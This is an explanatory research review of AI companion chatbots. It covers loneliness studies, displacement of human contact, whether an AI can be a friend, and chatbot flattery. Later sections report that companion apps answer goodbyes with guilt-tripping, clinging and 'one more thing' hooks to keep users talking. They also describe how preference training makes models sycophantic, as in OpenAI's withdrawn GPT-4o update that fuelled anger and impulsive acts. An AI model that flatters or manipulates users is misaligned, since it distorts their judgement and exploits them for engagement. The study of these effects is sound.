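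A survey can find that AI users are lonelier than other people even if AI makes them less lonely. Suppose that people who turn to AI for company start out 15 points lonelier than everyone else, and that the AI makes them 5 points less lonely. The survey will find that they are 10 points lonelier than other people, and a careless reader will conclude that AI causes loneliness, although in this example it closed a third of the gap.

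Survey results differ on whether heavier users are lonelier. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), the size of a person's social network and problematic use were better predictors.

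One experiment suggests that AI use can contribute to loneliness. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT users became less lonely when they gave up AI assistants for two weeks. But the experiment concerned assistants used for many purposes, and giving up a tool for work and homework may affect people differently from giving up a companion.

### Why the findings differ

The short experiments and the longer trials conflict less than they seem to. If an evening chat makes someone six points less lonely but the effect wears off overnight, a researcher who asks straight after each chat will find a benefit, while one who asks the next morning will not. De Freitas and colleagues asked straight after the chat, whereas Li's final questionnaire came on day 15, after the two weeks were over.

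Relief from loneliness can be worth having even if it has to be renewed every day. But the discomfort of loneliness helps push people to seek company, so someone whose chatbot eases it may make less effort to see others. Dunn compares chatbots with potato chips, which are fine for someone who is starving but no replacement for proper meals. The Replika trial gives this concern little support, because participants wanted company more during the first two weeks. However, they had agreed to use the app for only ten minutes a day, which would take up little of an evening spent alone.

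The result also depends heavily on the comparison group. In the 15-minute experiment, the AI lowered loneliness by 6.8 points. That was 11.7 points better than doing nothing, because sitting alone without a phone made people lonelier, but only 3.7 points better than YouTube and 0.3 points worse than chatting with a stranger. An app company could truthfully advertise the 11.7-point difference, but it could mislead because few lonely people spend their evenings doing nothing.

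The two studies also used different human partners, and neither compared the AI with an old friend. De Freitas and colleagues' participants talked once to an anonymous stranger they would never meet, while Li's students texted the same person on their own campus for two weeks. It isn't surprising that an AI could match the one-time stranger but not the regular texting partner.

Finally, the trials assign an AI to people who may not want one. In Shi, Fang and colleagues' experiments on confiding, people who had chosen to talk to an AI benefited much more from it than people who had wanted a human. A trial that averages both groups could understate the benefit to those who would choose a companion. It could also understate the harm, since someone who doesn't much like a chatbot is unlikely to let it take over their social life. After the Replika trial, only 14 of the 65 chatbot users who answered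 a follow-up survey had carried on with the app, compared with 40 of the 65 people who had played word games.

### Who gains and who loses?

People with the fewest friends might gain the most. According to the "social compensation" hypothesis, people who lack company find substitutes for it, and a cheap companion that is always available could be a valuable one. Stanford reports the fear that people with few ties will instead be drawn into intense use, see even less of other people and become lonelier. Zhang calls AI companionship a "social snack" that satisfies briefly without nourishing.

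If the second account is right, companions could widen social inequality. People with full social lives might use a chatbot for fun or to get through a bad night without being harmed, while people with no one to call might come to rely on it and become more isolated.

Zhang and colleagues found that people with smaller networks were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship and disclosed more to their chatbots. But network size, age, gender, relationship status and time on the app together explained only about 3% of the variation in who named companionship as their main reason. People with small networks also had lower well-being, as they do in most studies, but the researchers found no evidence that using chatbots for companionship made this disadvantage smaller or larger. This finding doesn't support the claim that companions make up for isolation, or the claim that they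 harm isolated people most.

The Replika trial also did not find that the chatbot affected vulnerable people differently. Guingrich and Graziano split the chatbot group into 31 more vulnerable and 47 less vulnerable people, based on mental health, loneliness, self-esteem and similar measures. The two groups reported about the same impact on their relationships. With so few people, the trial could have detected only a large difference.

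A 2026 review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, rates the evidence that companions relieve loneliness as "emerging" at most. It treats dependency and loss of human contact as documented for some groups of users, but not as measured effects on the whole population.

The biggest gap in this research is evidence about very lonely people. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, participants typically started with loneliness scores of about 35 to 40 out of 100, so many of them had little room to improve. Dunn says whether chatbots help severely lonely people is an urgent, unanswered question. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* reports that Cathy Fang, who led the MIT and OpenAI trial, would like to select such people in advance for a follow-up. That trial excluded anyone under 18 and used ChatGPT, not a companion app.

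### Older adults

Older people who live alone are often the first group that advocates of AI companions mention. Dunn also suggests a chatbot could be more valuable to isolated elderly people than to students, who have plenty of people around them. There are some trials with older adults, but most are small, and many tested robots instead of chatbots.

*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a review that pools the results of randomised trials, found only three that measured loneliness, with 190 participants in total. On average, loneliness fell by 0.67 standard deviations more in the groups with an AI or robot than in the control groups, which would be a substantial benefit. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so the true effect could be anything from a very large benefit to serious harm.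 The individual trials also had very different results. The pooled result is therefore almost no evidence either way about whether such systems reduce loneliness in older people.

Reviews with looser standards are more favourable. In *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults*, six of nine studies reported a significant reduction in loneliness, particularly those with social robots. However, some of the nine only compared people before and after, so the reduction may not be due to the AI. In the week-long experiment with Jessie, loneliness fell even among people who only filled in a questionnaire. The same problem affects a study of Amazon's Alexa with people aged 75 and over, described in *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, if their lower loneliness afterwards is the only evidence. That review also covers a trial of a parrot-shaped robot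 that hatched from an egg and grew up. People who had the robot differed significantly in loneliness from a control group.

One of the more promising studies followed 60 older adults who lived alone, half of whom had an AI care robot for two months. According to *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, loneliness, social isolation and depression changed more favourably in the group with the robot. In interviews, participants said that they valued the robot's company, and that it had restored some routine to their days and made them more confident that they could manage. Because the robot was physically present in the home and helped to organise the day, these results may not carry over to a companion app on a phone.

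## Does talking to AI replace talking to people?

Using AI probably reduces contact with other people, but only modestly. The best experiment involved people who used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks, and the evidence about AI companions is weaker. Loneliness is a poor measure of this contact, because someone can see fewer people without feeling lonelier.

### Displacement or practice?

According to the displacement hypothesis, time or intimacy with AI replaces time or intimacy with people. Researchers raised the same worry about the internet in the 1990s. The simplest version is that someone who spends an evening with a chatbot can't spend it with friends. But the chatbot takes time from friends only if the user would otherwise have seen them, and many users would have watched television.

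Intimacy can shift to AI even if someone spends little time talking to it. Someone who has told a chatbot about a bad day at work may no longer feel like telling their partner. Human company may also start to seem like hard work. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reports interviews with young adults who had AI partners. One participant said that talking to her companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. Another woman said she had got used to having her feelings validated and felt less able to comfort other people.

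The rival hypothesis is that AI helps people get on with others by giving them practice and encouragement. *VChatter* (2025) tested AI characters as a form of exposure therapy, in which people with social anxiety gradually face situations they fear. Participants were less anxious afterwards and more willing to socialise. But the study only compared participants before and after using the tool, and the researchers designed it to prepare people for human contact, which isn't the purpose of most companion apps.

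Ordinary chatbots sometimes encourage users to connect with other people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed the conversations from the month-long MIT and OpenAI trial. In the text version, an automated classifier found that about 23% of ChatGPT's messages reminded users of the value of human connection and 15% suggested a social activity. These figures don't show whether users followed the suggestions.

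### Two weeks without AI

If AI displaces human contact, people who stop using AI should have more contact with other people. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked whether participants had used ChatGPT on any device.

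In-person contact increased by 0.18 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 57th percentile. In daily reports, the two-week group also interacted with more people, and the gap widened over the fortnight. The increase in time spent socialising was not significant on average, but it also grew over that period.

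In the experiment, participants without AI socialised more, and they didn't report working significantly longer. This provides no evidence that AI gives people more time for friends by finishing their work sooner, though it could in principle.

Some of the extra contact came from asking people for help, which is less efficient than asking ChatGPT but starts a lot of small talk. In written answers at the end, 7.7% of the two-week group mentioned asking others for something they would normally have got from AI, such as a recipe from a relative. A larger share (18.8%) described seeking out more interaction in general, while 42.3% noticed little or no change.

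The size of the effect is uncertain. Participants reported their own social lives and knew they were giving up AI, so some may have noticed or exaggerated changes they expected. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Everyone had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it.

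We can learn less about AI companions from the experiment, because relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected. The effect could be larger for companion users, who rely on AI for something friends usually provide, or smaller if they have fewer friends to turn to. Repeating the experiment with committed users of companion apps would be useful.

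Trials that gave people an AI have found less displacement than this trial, which took one away. Guingrich and Graziano found that three weeks with Replika had no significant effect on social health. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering AI with a neutral one over three weeks. The flattering version didn't reduce the time people spent with others, but it left them slightly less satisfied with that time (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

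These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues. A few short sessions a week barely change a person's routine, whereas a regular user may have stopped asking people for help years ago. In the two-week experiment, loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, which fits this explanation.

### A year with Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the longest study of displacement among companion users, *Living with AI Companions*. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app more intensively at follow-up spent less time with others in person, as did those who used chatbots more for companionship or confided in them more. People who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

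The links are small. Use that was one standard deviation more intensive went with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person time. Each standard deviation of in-person time went with about 0.14 standard deviations of well-being. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link between use and well-being that runs through in-person time:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

This is well under a tenth of a point on the seven-point well-being scale. After Zhang and colleagues accounted for in-person contact, a link of −0.05 to −0.06 between chatbot use and well-being remained, more than twice as large as the part explained by in-person contact. The remaining link wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show it was zero. Their estimates therefore don't support their claim that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link.

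A bigger problem is that the researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, alongside well-being and current chatbot use, so they can't tell whether anyone's social contact fell during the year, or whether it fell before or after their chatbot use rose. The single question also counted time with classmates and co-workers. Someone who lost their job would probably see fewer people, feel worse and have more time for Character.AI, and their answers would look the same as those of someone who had replaced time with people with time on the chatbot.

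Almost 63% of the original participants didn't return. Most of them had left Prolific, the website used for recruitment, so the researchers couldn't contact them. That is less worrying than if they had quit out of distress, but the people who returned had still started out with lower well-being and used chatbots less intensively than those who didn't. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had measured but couldn't correct for any others.

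Average life satisfaction was also lower in the second survey (4.41 out of 7, compared with 4.99), but this isn't evidence that the app caused harm, because the first figure includes everyone and the second includes only the less happy group who came back.

### Whom people want to confide in

People's preferences can change before their behaviour does. In their fourth study, Shi and colleagues asked 981 people whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with AI, humans, or both. Participants answered before and after 28 days of daily conversations with ChatGPT.

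Shi and colleagues analysed the same trial as Fang and colleagues. Both papers report the same number of participants, the same 28-day length and the same nine experimental conditions, and Shi and colleagues refer readers to the other paper for further outcomes. The two papers examine different questions, but they shouldn't count as two independent studies.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
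|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

After a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT, the share of people choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points and the share choosing a human fell by 10.3. Non-personal conversations made almost no difference, so just getting used to ChatGPT can't explain the shift. Even in the personal group, far more people still chose a human than chose AI.

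In the table, 31.6% of the personal group already chose AI at the start, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Random assignment should have produced groups with similar preferences, and if the groups were roughly equal in size, chance would rarely produce such a gap. A likely reason is that the analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been quicker to abandon a month of personal conversations, so those who stayed in that group were more open to it. If people who grew less willing to confide in AI during the month also dropped out, the shift among those who stayed would be larger than the shift among everyone who enrolled.

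It is also unclear whether people acted on their new preferences. Fang and colleagues found that participants socialised very slightly less by the end of the month, but the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot. Among participants who had little social contact to begin with, those assigned personal topics ended up socialising slightly less than those assigned open-ended topics. This would be worrying if it held up, but it is one of many comparisons.

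People who chose to talk to ChatGPT for longer also socialised less, but average use was about five minutes a day, which is too little to replace much time with other people.

### Drifting into emotional use

Many people with AI companions never set out to find one. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that emotional support usually grows out of ordinary tasks. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about the colleague who will receive it. The AI responds warmly, and the next time something goes wrong, the user thinks of it sooner. The paper calls this "path dependence", meaning that earlier choices influence later ones. Its main evidence for the later steps in this process is the same 28-day trial.

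*My Boyfriend is AI* found that relationships with AI in a Reddit community of over 27,000 members often developed unintentionally from practical use. This shows that practical use can become emotional, but not how often it does.

*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who talked to AI for social purposes. About three quarters named a general-purpose chatbot as their companion, and people with practical motives tended to feel closer to it. This fits the account that people drift from practical use into companionship, but it doesn't show which came first.

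Of the 331 people in Zhang and colleagues' follow-up who still used chatbots after a year, 173 had described their relationship with the chatbots in terms of companionship at the start and 217 did so at the end. Those who had used Character.AI more intensively at the start used it more for companionship later. But they had all chosen an app for talking to characters, so these findings may not apply to someone who starts using ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet.

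The trial gives mixed support to the idea that people drift towards confiding in AI. People in the non-personal group didn't do so, but their daily prompts included topics such as how historical events shaped modern technology, which left few openings for personal remarks. In the open-ended group, who could discuss anything, only about 10% of conversations were classed as emotional support, yet the share of people who would choose AI for personal issues rose by 9.5 percentage points. This group's conversations were closer to everyday use, although people who have to talk to a chatbot every day may run out of tasks and start talking about themselves.

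Some people probably drift into using AI for emotional reasons, but the share of ordinary users who do is unknown. Most participants in Zhao and colleagues' study used ChatGPT mainly for practical purposes, and a fifth said they had never used AI socially.

### Can an AI be a friend?

Sherry Turkle, an MIT psychologist who has studied people's relationships with machines for decades, thinks an AI can't be a real friend. Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023) reports her saying that people have found "the pleasures of companionship without the demands of friendship". If she is wrong, swapping some human company for an AI might not be much of a loss.

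In *Artificial Intimacy*, a 2023 lecture, Turkle argued that chatbots can only simulate empathy because they have not lived a human life and do not feel the loss or love that people describe to them. She also objects to how they present themselves. Cooperman (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy*, quotes her as saying that "whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception".

The demands of friendship matter because meeting them is part of what makes someone a friend. A person who drives a friend to the airport at five in the morning gives up sleep when they could have said no, and can expect a similar favour one day. A companion app answers whoever opens it, so its replies are not a sign that the user has been chosen over anyone else. The user also never has to be patient with the app or do it favours.

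Defenders of friendship with machines often start from Aristotle, who distinguished three kinds of friendship, based on usefulness, pleasure or good character. An AI can be useful and pleasant. The dispute is about whether it can be a friend of the third kind, in which two people admire each other and each wishes the other well for the other's sake. *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development* lists conditions that philosophers have proposed for this kind of friendship, including mutuality, authenticity, equality and a shared life.

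The philosopher John Danaher argues in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* that a robot could plausibly meet this standard. We judge a human friend's goodwill by how the friend behaves over time, because we can't look inside their mind to check that it is real. Danaher thinks we should judge a robot the same way. If it consistently acts as a friend would, we have the same grounds for calling it one.

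This is a good reply to anyone who demands proof of a robot's inner life when we never demand it of people. But we have evidence about other people beyond their behaviour, because they are built like us and we know that we have feelings. We can also explain a chatbot's friendly behaviour without assuming it has feelings, since a company trained a model to produce it. Today's companions can also fail Danaher's own test of consistent behaviour, as Replika's did when the company changed its characters in 2023. That counts against current products more than against Danaher, whose claim is about what robots could be.

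Others look for a middle position. *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* treats friendship as a matter of degree and argues that people can already be friends with social robots to some extent. Hornsby calls such bonds "quasi-friendships" and distinguishes deluded users, who believe a robot is their friend, from users who knowingly play at friendship.

Sahandi and Banks found that people could feel very close to an AI without believing that it had feelings, so nobody has deceived those users about its nature. But another of Turkle's worries applies even to them. On her website, she warns that people may come to feel that "pretend empathy is empathy enough" and expect less of each other. The small drop in satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found gives this a little support, though their participants had talked to an AI designed to agree with them.

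Danaher also argues, more modestly, that even if robots can't be friends of character, they can be useful or pleasant friends and complement people's human friendships. Experiments can test whether they do, and the answer doesn't depend on whether an AI counts as a friend. Someone could stop phoning their mother for recipes because they ask ChatGPT instead, without regarding ChatGPT as a friend.

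## How do chatbots flatter users and keep them talking?

Chatbots flatter users largely because developers train them on people's reactions to single replies, and people often react well to agreement. Several companion apps also put emotional pressure on users who try to leave. Both behaviors can help a product in the short run, though there is little evidence about how far companies intend them.

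### What a company gains from a longer chat

The value of a longer chat depends on how a product earns money. An app that plays ads earns more the longer people stay. With a flat monthly subscription, longer chats bring in no extra money and use more computing power, but the company still needs the user to renew. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) notes that many companion apps have sessions as long as those of gaming platforms but lose a lot of users over time.

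Shi and colleagues argue that companies train flattering systems because they reward time spent, message volume and return visits. They want regulators to stop companies from using these measures in emotional support. The incentive is real, but it doesn't show what any particular company did, and companies seldom publish what they train for. OpenAI has described one case in detail, in which the problem involved users' ratings of replies rather than a target for time spent.

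### Saying goodbye to a companion app

People often say goodbye to a chatbot, which clearly signals that they are about to leave. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found one in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, 11.5% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion, and 11.8% of those in their own week-long loneliness experiment. Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell, and more than half of the longest did.

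The researchers then tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion. Then the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each app, for a total of 1,200 goodbyes. Two researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
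|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Suggesting that leaving will hurt the companion | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | An offer to show a selfie taken that day | 16% |
| Holding the user back | "No, you're not going", with a grab at the arm | 13% |
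| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.)

PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies (59%), followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Flourish had none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish, or 374 replies out of 1,000. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

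The paper's summary calls these "real farewells", but GPT-4o played every user in this test. It always left after four exchanges, when even a polite person might say "You're leaving already?". On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random. Some may have been written as jealous or domineering, and a user who chose such a character might expect it to object. The test is good evidence that these apps readily produce manipulative replies to goodbyes, but it can't show how often real users receive them.

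The study by De Freitas and colleagues also can't show who is responsible. It leaves open whether the replies come from developers' instructions, from training that rewards engagement, or from an unplanned effect of training. A model trained on a lot of romantic fiction might act like a clingy lover without anyone intending it. Still, the result for Flourish suggests that developers can avoid such replies, and a company that has read the study can't claim to be unaware of them.

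### Whether the tactics work

De Freitas and colleagues tested the tactics in three experiments with 3,458 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie. A pop-up then told them to send a farewell, and Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, assigned at random. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

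The table shows what they did next. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, from 0 to 100.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent | Would stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Something to miss ("one more thing") | 3.60 | 98 | 43 (not significant) |
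| Holding the user back | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 (not significant) |
| Hurting the companion | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. The reported increase in engagement of "up to 14x" refers only to the number of messages people sent after the "one more thing" reply. The ratio is so large because hardly anyone wrote anything after the neutral goodbye. The most effective reply added about three messages, of roughly five words each, and 82 seconds.

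The effect on one evening is small, but an app with millions of users could collect a lot of extra minutes this way. The experiment may also overstate the effect, because participants said goodbye when a pop-up prompted them, and someone who has to catch a bus would probably be harder to keep talking. Most people would also reply to "one more thing" from anyone, because it leaves the conversation unfinished.

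Curiosity seems to explain why the "one more thing" reply works best. In another experiment, 1,160 people received either that reply or the neutral goodbye after chatting for 5 or 15 minutes. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but both groups expected to enjoy continuing equally (about 57). It worked just as well after 5 minutes as after 15, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on much of a bond with the chatbot.

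The pushier replies kept people writing partly by making them angry. Angrier participants wrote more, but anger didn't account for the extra time they spent, so many probably sent a quick retort and left. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the increase with any tactic. The evidence about feelings is weaker than the message counts, because the researchers didn't randomise the feelings and participants rated them only after any extra chat.

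Some people also kept talking out of politeness. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote at least one more message after saying they were leaving. About 75% of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% did so politely or otherwise softened their exit. One participant, whose companion had just tried to hold them back by force, offered to return "after 8:00 pm EST".

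These tactics can annoy customers, but some are much riskier for the company than others. People who read the "holding back" or "hurting the companion" replies were much more likely to say they would quit the app, criticise it to others and hold the company legally liable. "One more thing" had no significant effect on any of these measures, though people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so they apparently noticed the tactic and didn't much mind. (The neutral reply was a rather curt "Okay. That's all for now", so a comparison with a friendly goodbye might have shown that "one more thing" does put some people off.) Customer complaints may therefore get rid of the crudest tactics but leave "one more thing", the most effective, in place.

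### How training produces flattery

Retention tactics appear at the end of a chat, but sycophancy can affect any reply. It can arise without developers intending it, through the ordinary practice of training a model on human ratings. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this process mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. The process has three steps.

1. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one.
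2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score that predicts these choices. In the standard version, the chance that reply A beats reply B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). If people choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one 60% of the time, the agreeing reply ends up with a score about 0.41 higher.
3. The developer adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring replies without moving too far from its original behaviour. In an idealised case where all agreeing replies have one score and all correcting replies another, the result is

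new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × score gap)

β (beta) is how hard the developer pushes. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time before training. With the gap of 0.41, it will agree 39% of the time at β = 1, 59% at β = 3 and 96% at β = 10. These values of β are only illustrations, but they show how training can turn a mild preference among raters into a very strong tendency in the chatbot. If the chatbot hardly ever agreed with the belief before training, the same training has much less effect. If raters prefer corrections, the gap is negative and training makes the chatbot less sycophantic.

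*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence of what raters prefer, using 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose, though no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. They also favoured truthful replies. When the researchers optimised replies against the reward model used for Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

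Shapira and colleagues also found mixed results. They used factual prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring replies made the chatbot more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

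Newer research casts some doubt on the idea that raters simply like agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) points out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. In the three sets of human ratings it examined, ties were the most common result. When one reply was more agreeable, people preferred it about 59% of the time in two of the sets and 52% in the third. Much of that preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it.

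When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims on Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public compare chatbots, the more agreeable reply won far more often than it lost, by a margin of 23.4 percentage points. In the newest dataset, designed to capture diverse values, such replies lost slightly more often than they won. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people favour agreement most when they are rating replies to their own messages. The Chatbot Arena result fits this, though the datasets differ in many other ways. If they are right, training on users' thumbs-up ratings is especially risky, because the person rating the reply also wants to be told they are right.

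Developers increasingly use AI judges in place of human raters, which can also lead to flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour flattery, including empathy and supportiveness, and trained a small model on the judge's scores. Emphasising these values in the judge led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. The effect was modest even though the values were chosen to produce it, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

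### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI was concerned enough to change the model's written instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The company later removed GPT-4o itself, which upset many users, but in April it was only reversing the update. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

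In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also made changes to memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and the company didn't publish a test of how much each change contributed.

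OpenAI's checks before the release missed the update's sycophancy. The update did well on standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI then gave it to a small group of users, who liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the users' response. A trial that asks users whether they like a model is unlikely to detect excessive flattery.

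The episode also shows that people's first reaction to flattery may not last. OpenAI blamed itself for focusing on short-term feedback and neglecting how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. People enjoy a compliment, but praise soon means little when a chatbot praises everything. A company that wants people to stay for years therefore has some reason to limit flattery, so the commercial incentive is less one-sided than critics often suggest.

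### What flattery does to people's judgement

A chatbot that takes the user's side in a quarrel could make the quarrel worse. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how often 11 models do this, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and others vote on who was in the wrong. The vote had gone against the poster in every case, but the models endorsed the poster's actions 51% of the time on average.

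The researchers also gave the models 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, including lies and forgery, and report that the models endorsed 47% of those on which they took a clear side. A typical model took a side on only about 1,432 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of the full set. That is still a lot for statements like a plan to forge a supervisor's signature.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested how sycophantic replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people exchanged eight rounds of messages with a sycophantic or critical chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

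People who received flattering replies were more convinced that they were right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.04 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined disputes and by 0.49 in the real ones. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received criticism. This may be partly because the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

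Participants rated the flattering replies as better advice, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Many called it "objective" or "fair", and in one of the experiments the effects were stronger among people who saw it as objective. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in the reply but didn't protect their judgement from the flattery. Labelling chatbots as AI is therefore unlikely to help much on its own.

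These experiments compare flattery with criticism, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Nobody knew who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some people who became more willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. A chatbot that always blames the user would also be a bad adviser.

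The researchers also measured intentions straight after a single conversation. They didn't check whether anyone made up with the other person, or whether the effect lasted until the next day. The experiments are strong evidence that one flattering chat can change how people see a dispute, and much weaker evidence that chatbots are damaging relationships on a large scale. (Persuasion on behalf of an advertiser or a politician is a different matter, because a flattering chatbot pushes people towards what they already think.)

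### Warmer and less accurate

A companion needs to be warm, and training a model for warmth can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

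In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. It grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages. For example, most models will say that coughing does not stop a heart attack, but according to the paper, a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response" and go along with the idea.

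Retraining a model can damage it in other ways, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether warmth was the cause. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and accuracy fell only slightly or improved. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

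This need not conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that a friendly tone made no difference to how far flattery swayed people. They changed the tone of a reply and kept its message the same, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues trained models for tone and found that their answers changed too. Kirk and colleagues found a similar effect using a quite different method, a steering vector that made a model seek a relationship with the user and also raised its sycophancy scores.

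Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models learn the link between warmth and inaccuracy from people, who often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings. If so, developers could train models on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as a good therapist's replies. The results don't show that every warm chatbot is inaccurate. Large developers use more elaborate training than this experiment did, and the study didn't test an actual companion app. But small companies that build companions often adapt an existing model in much the same way as the experiment did, and their users will include sad people with mistaken beliefs.

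### Have developers reduced the problem?

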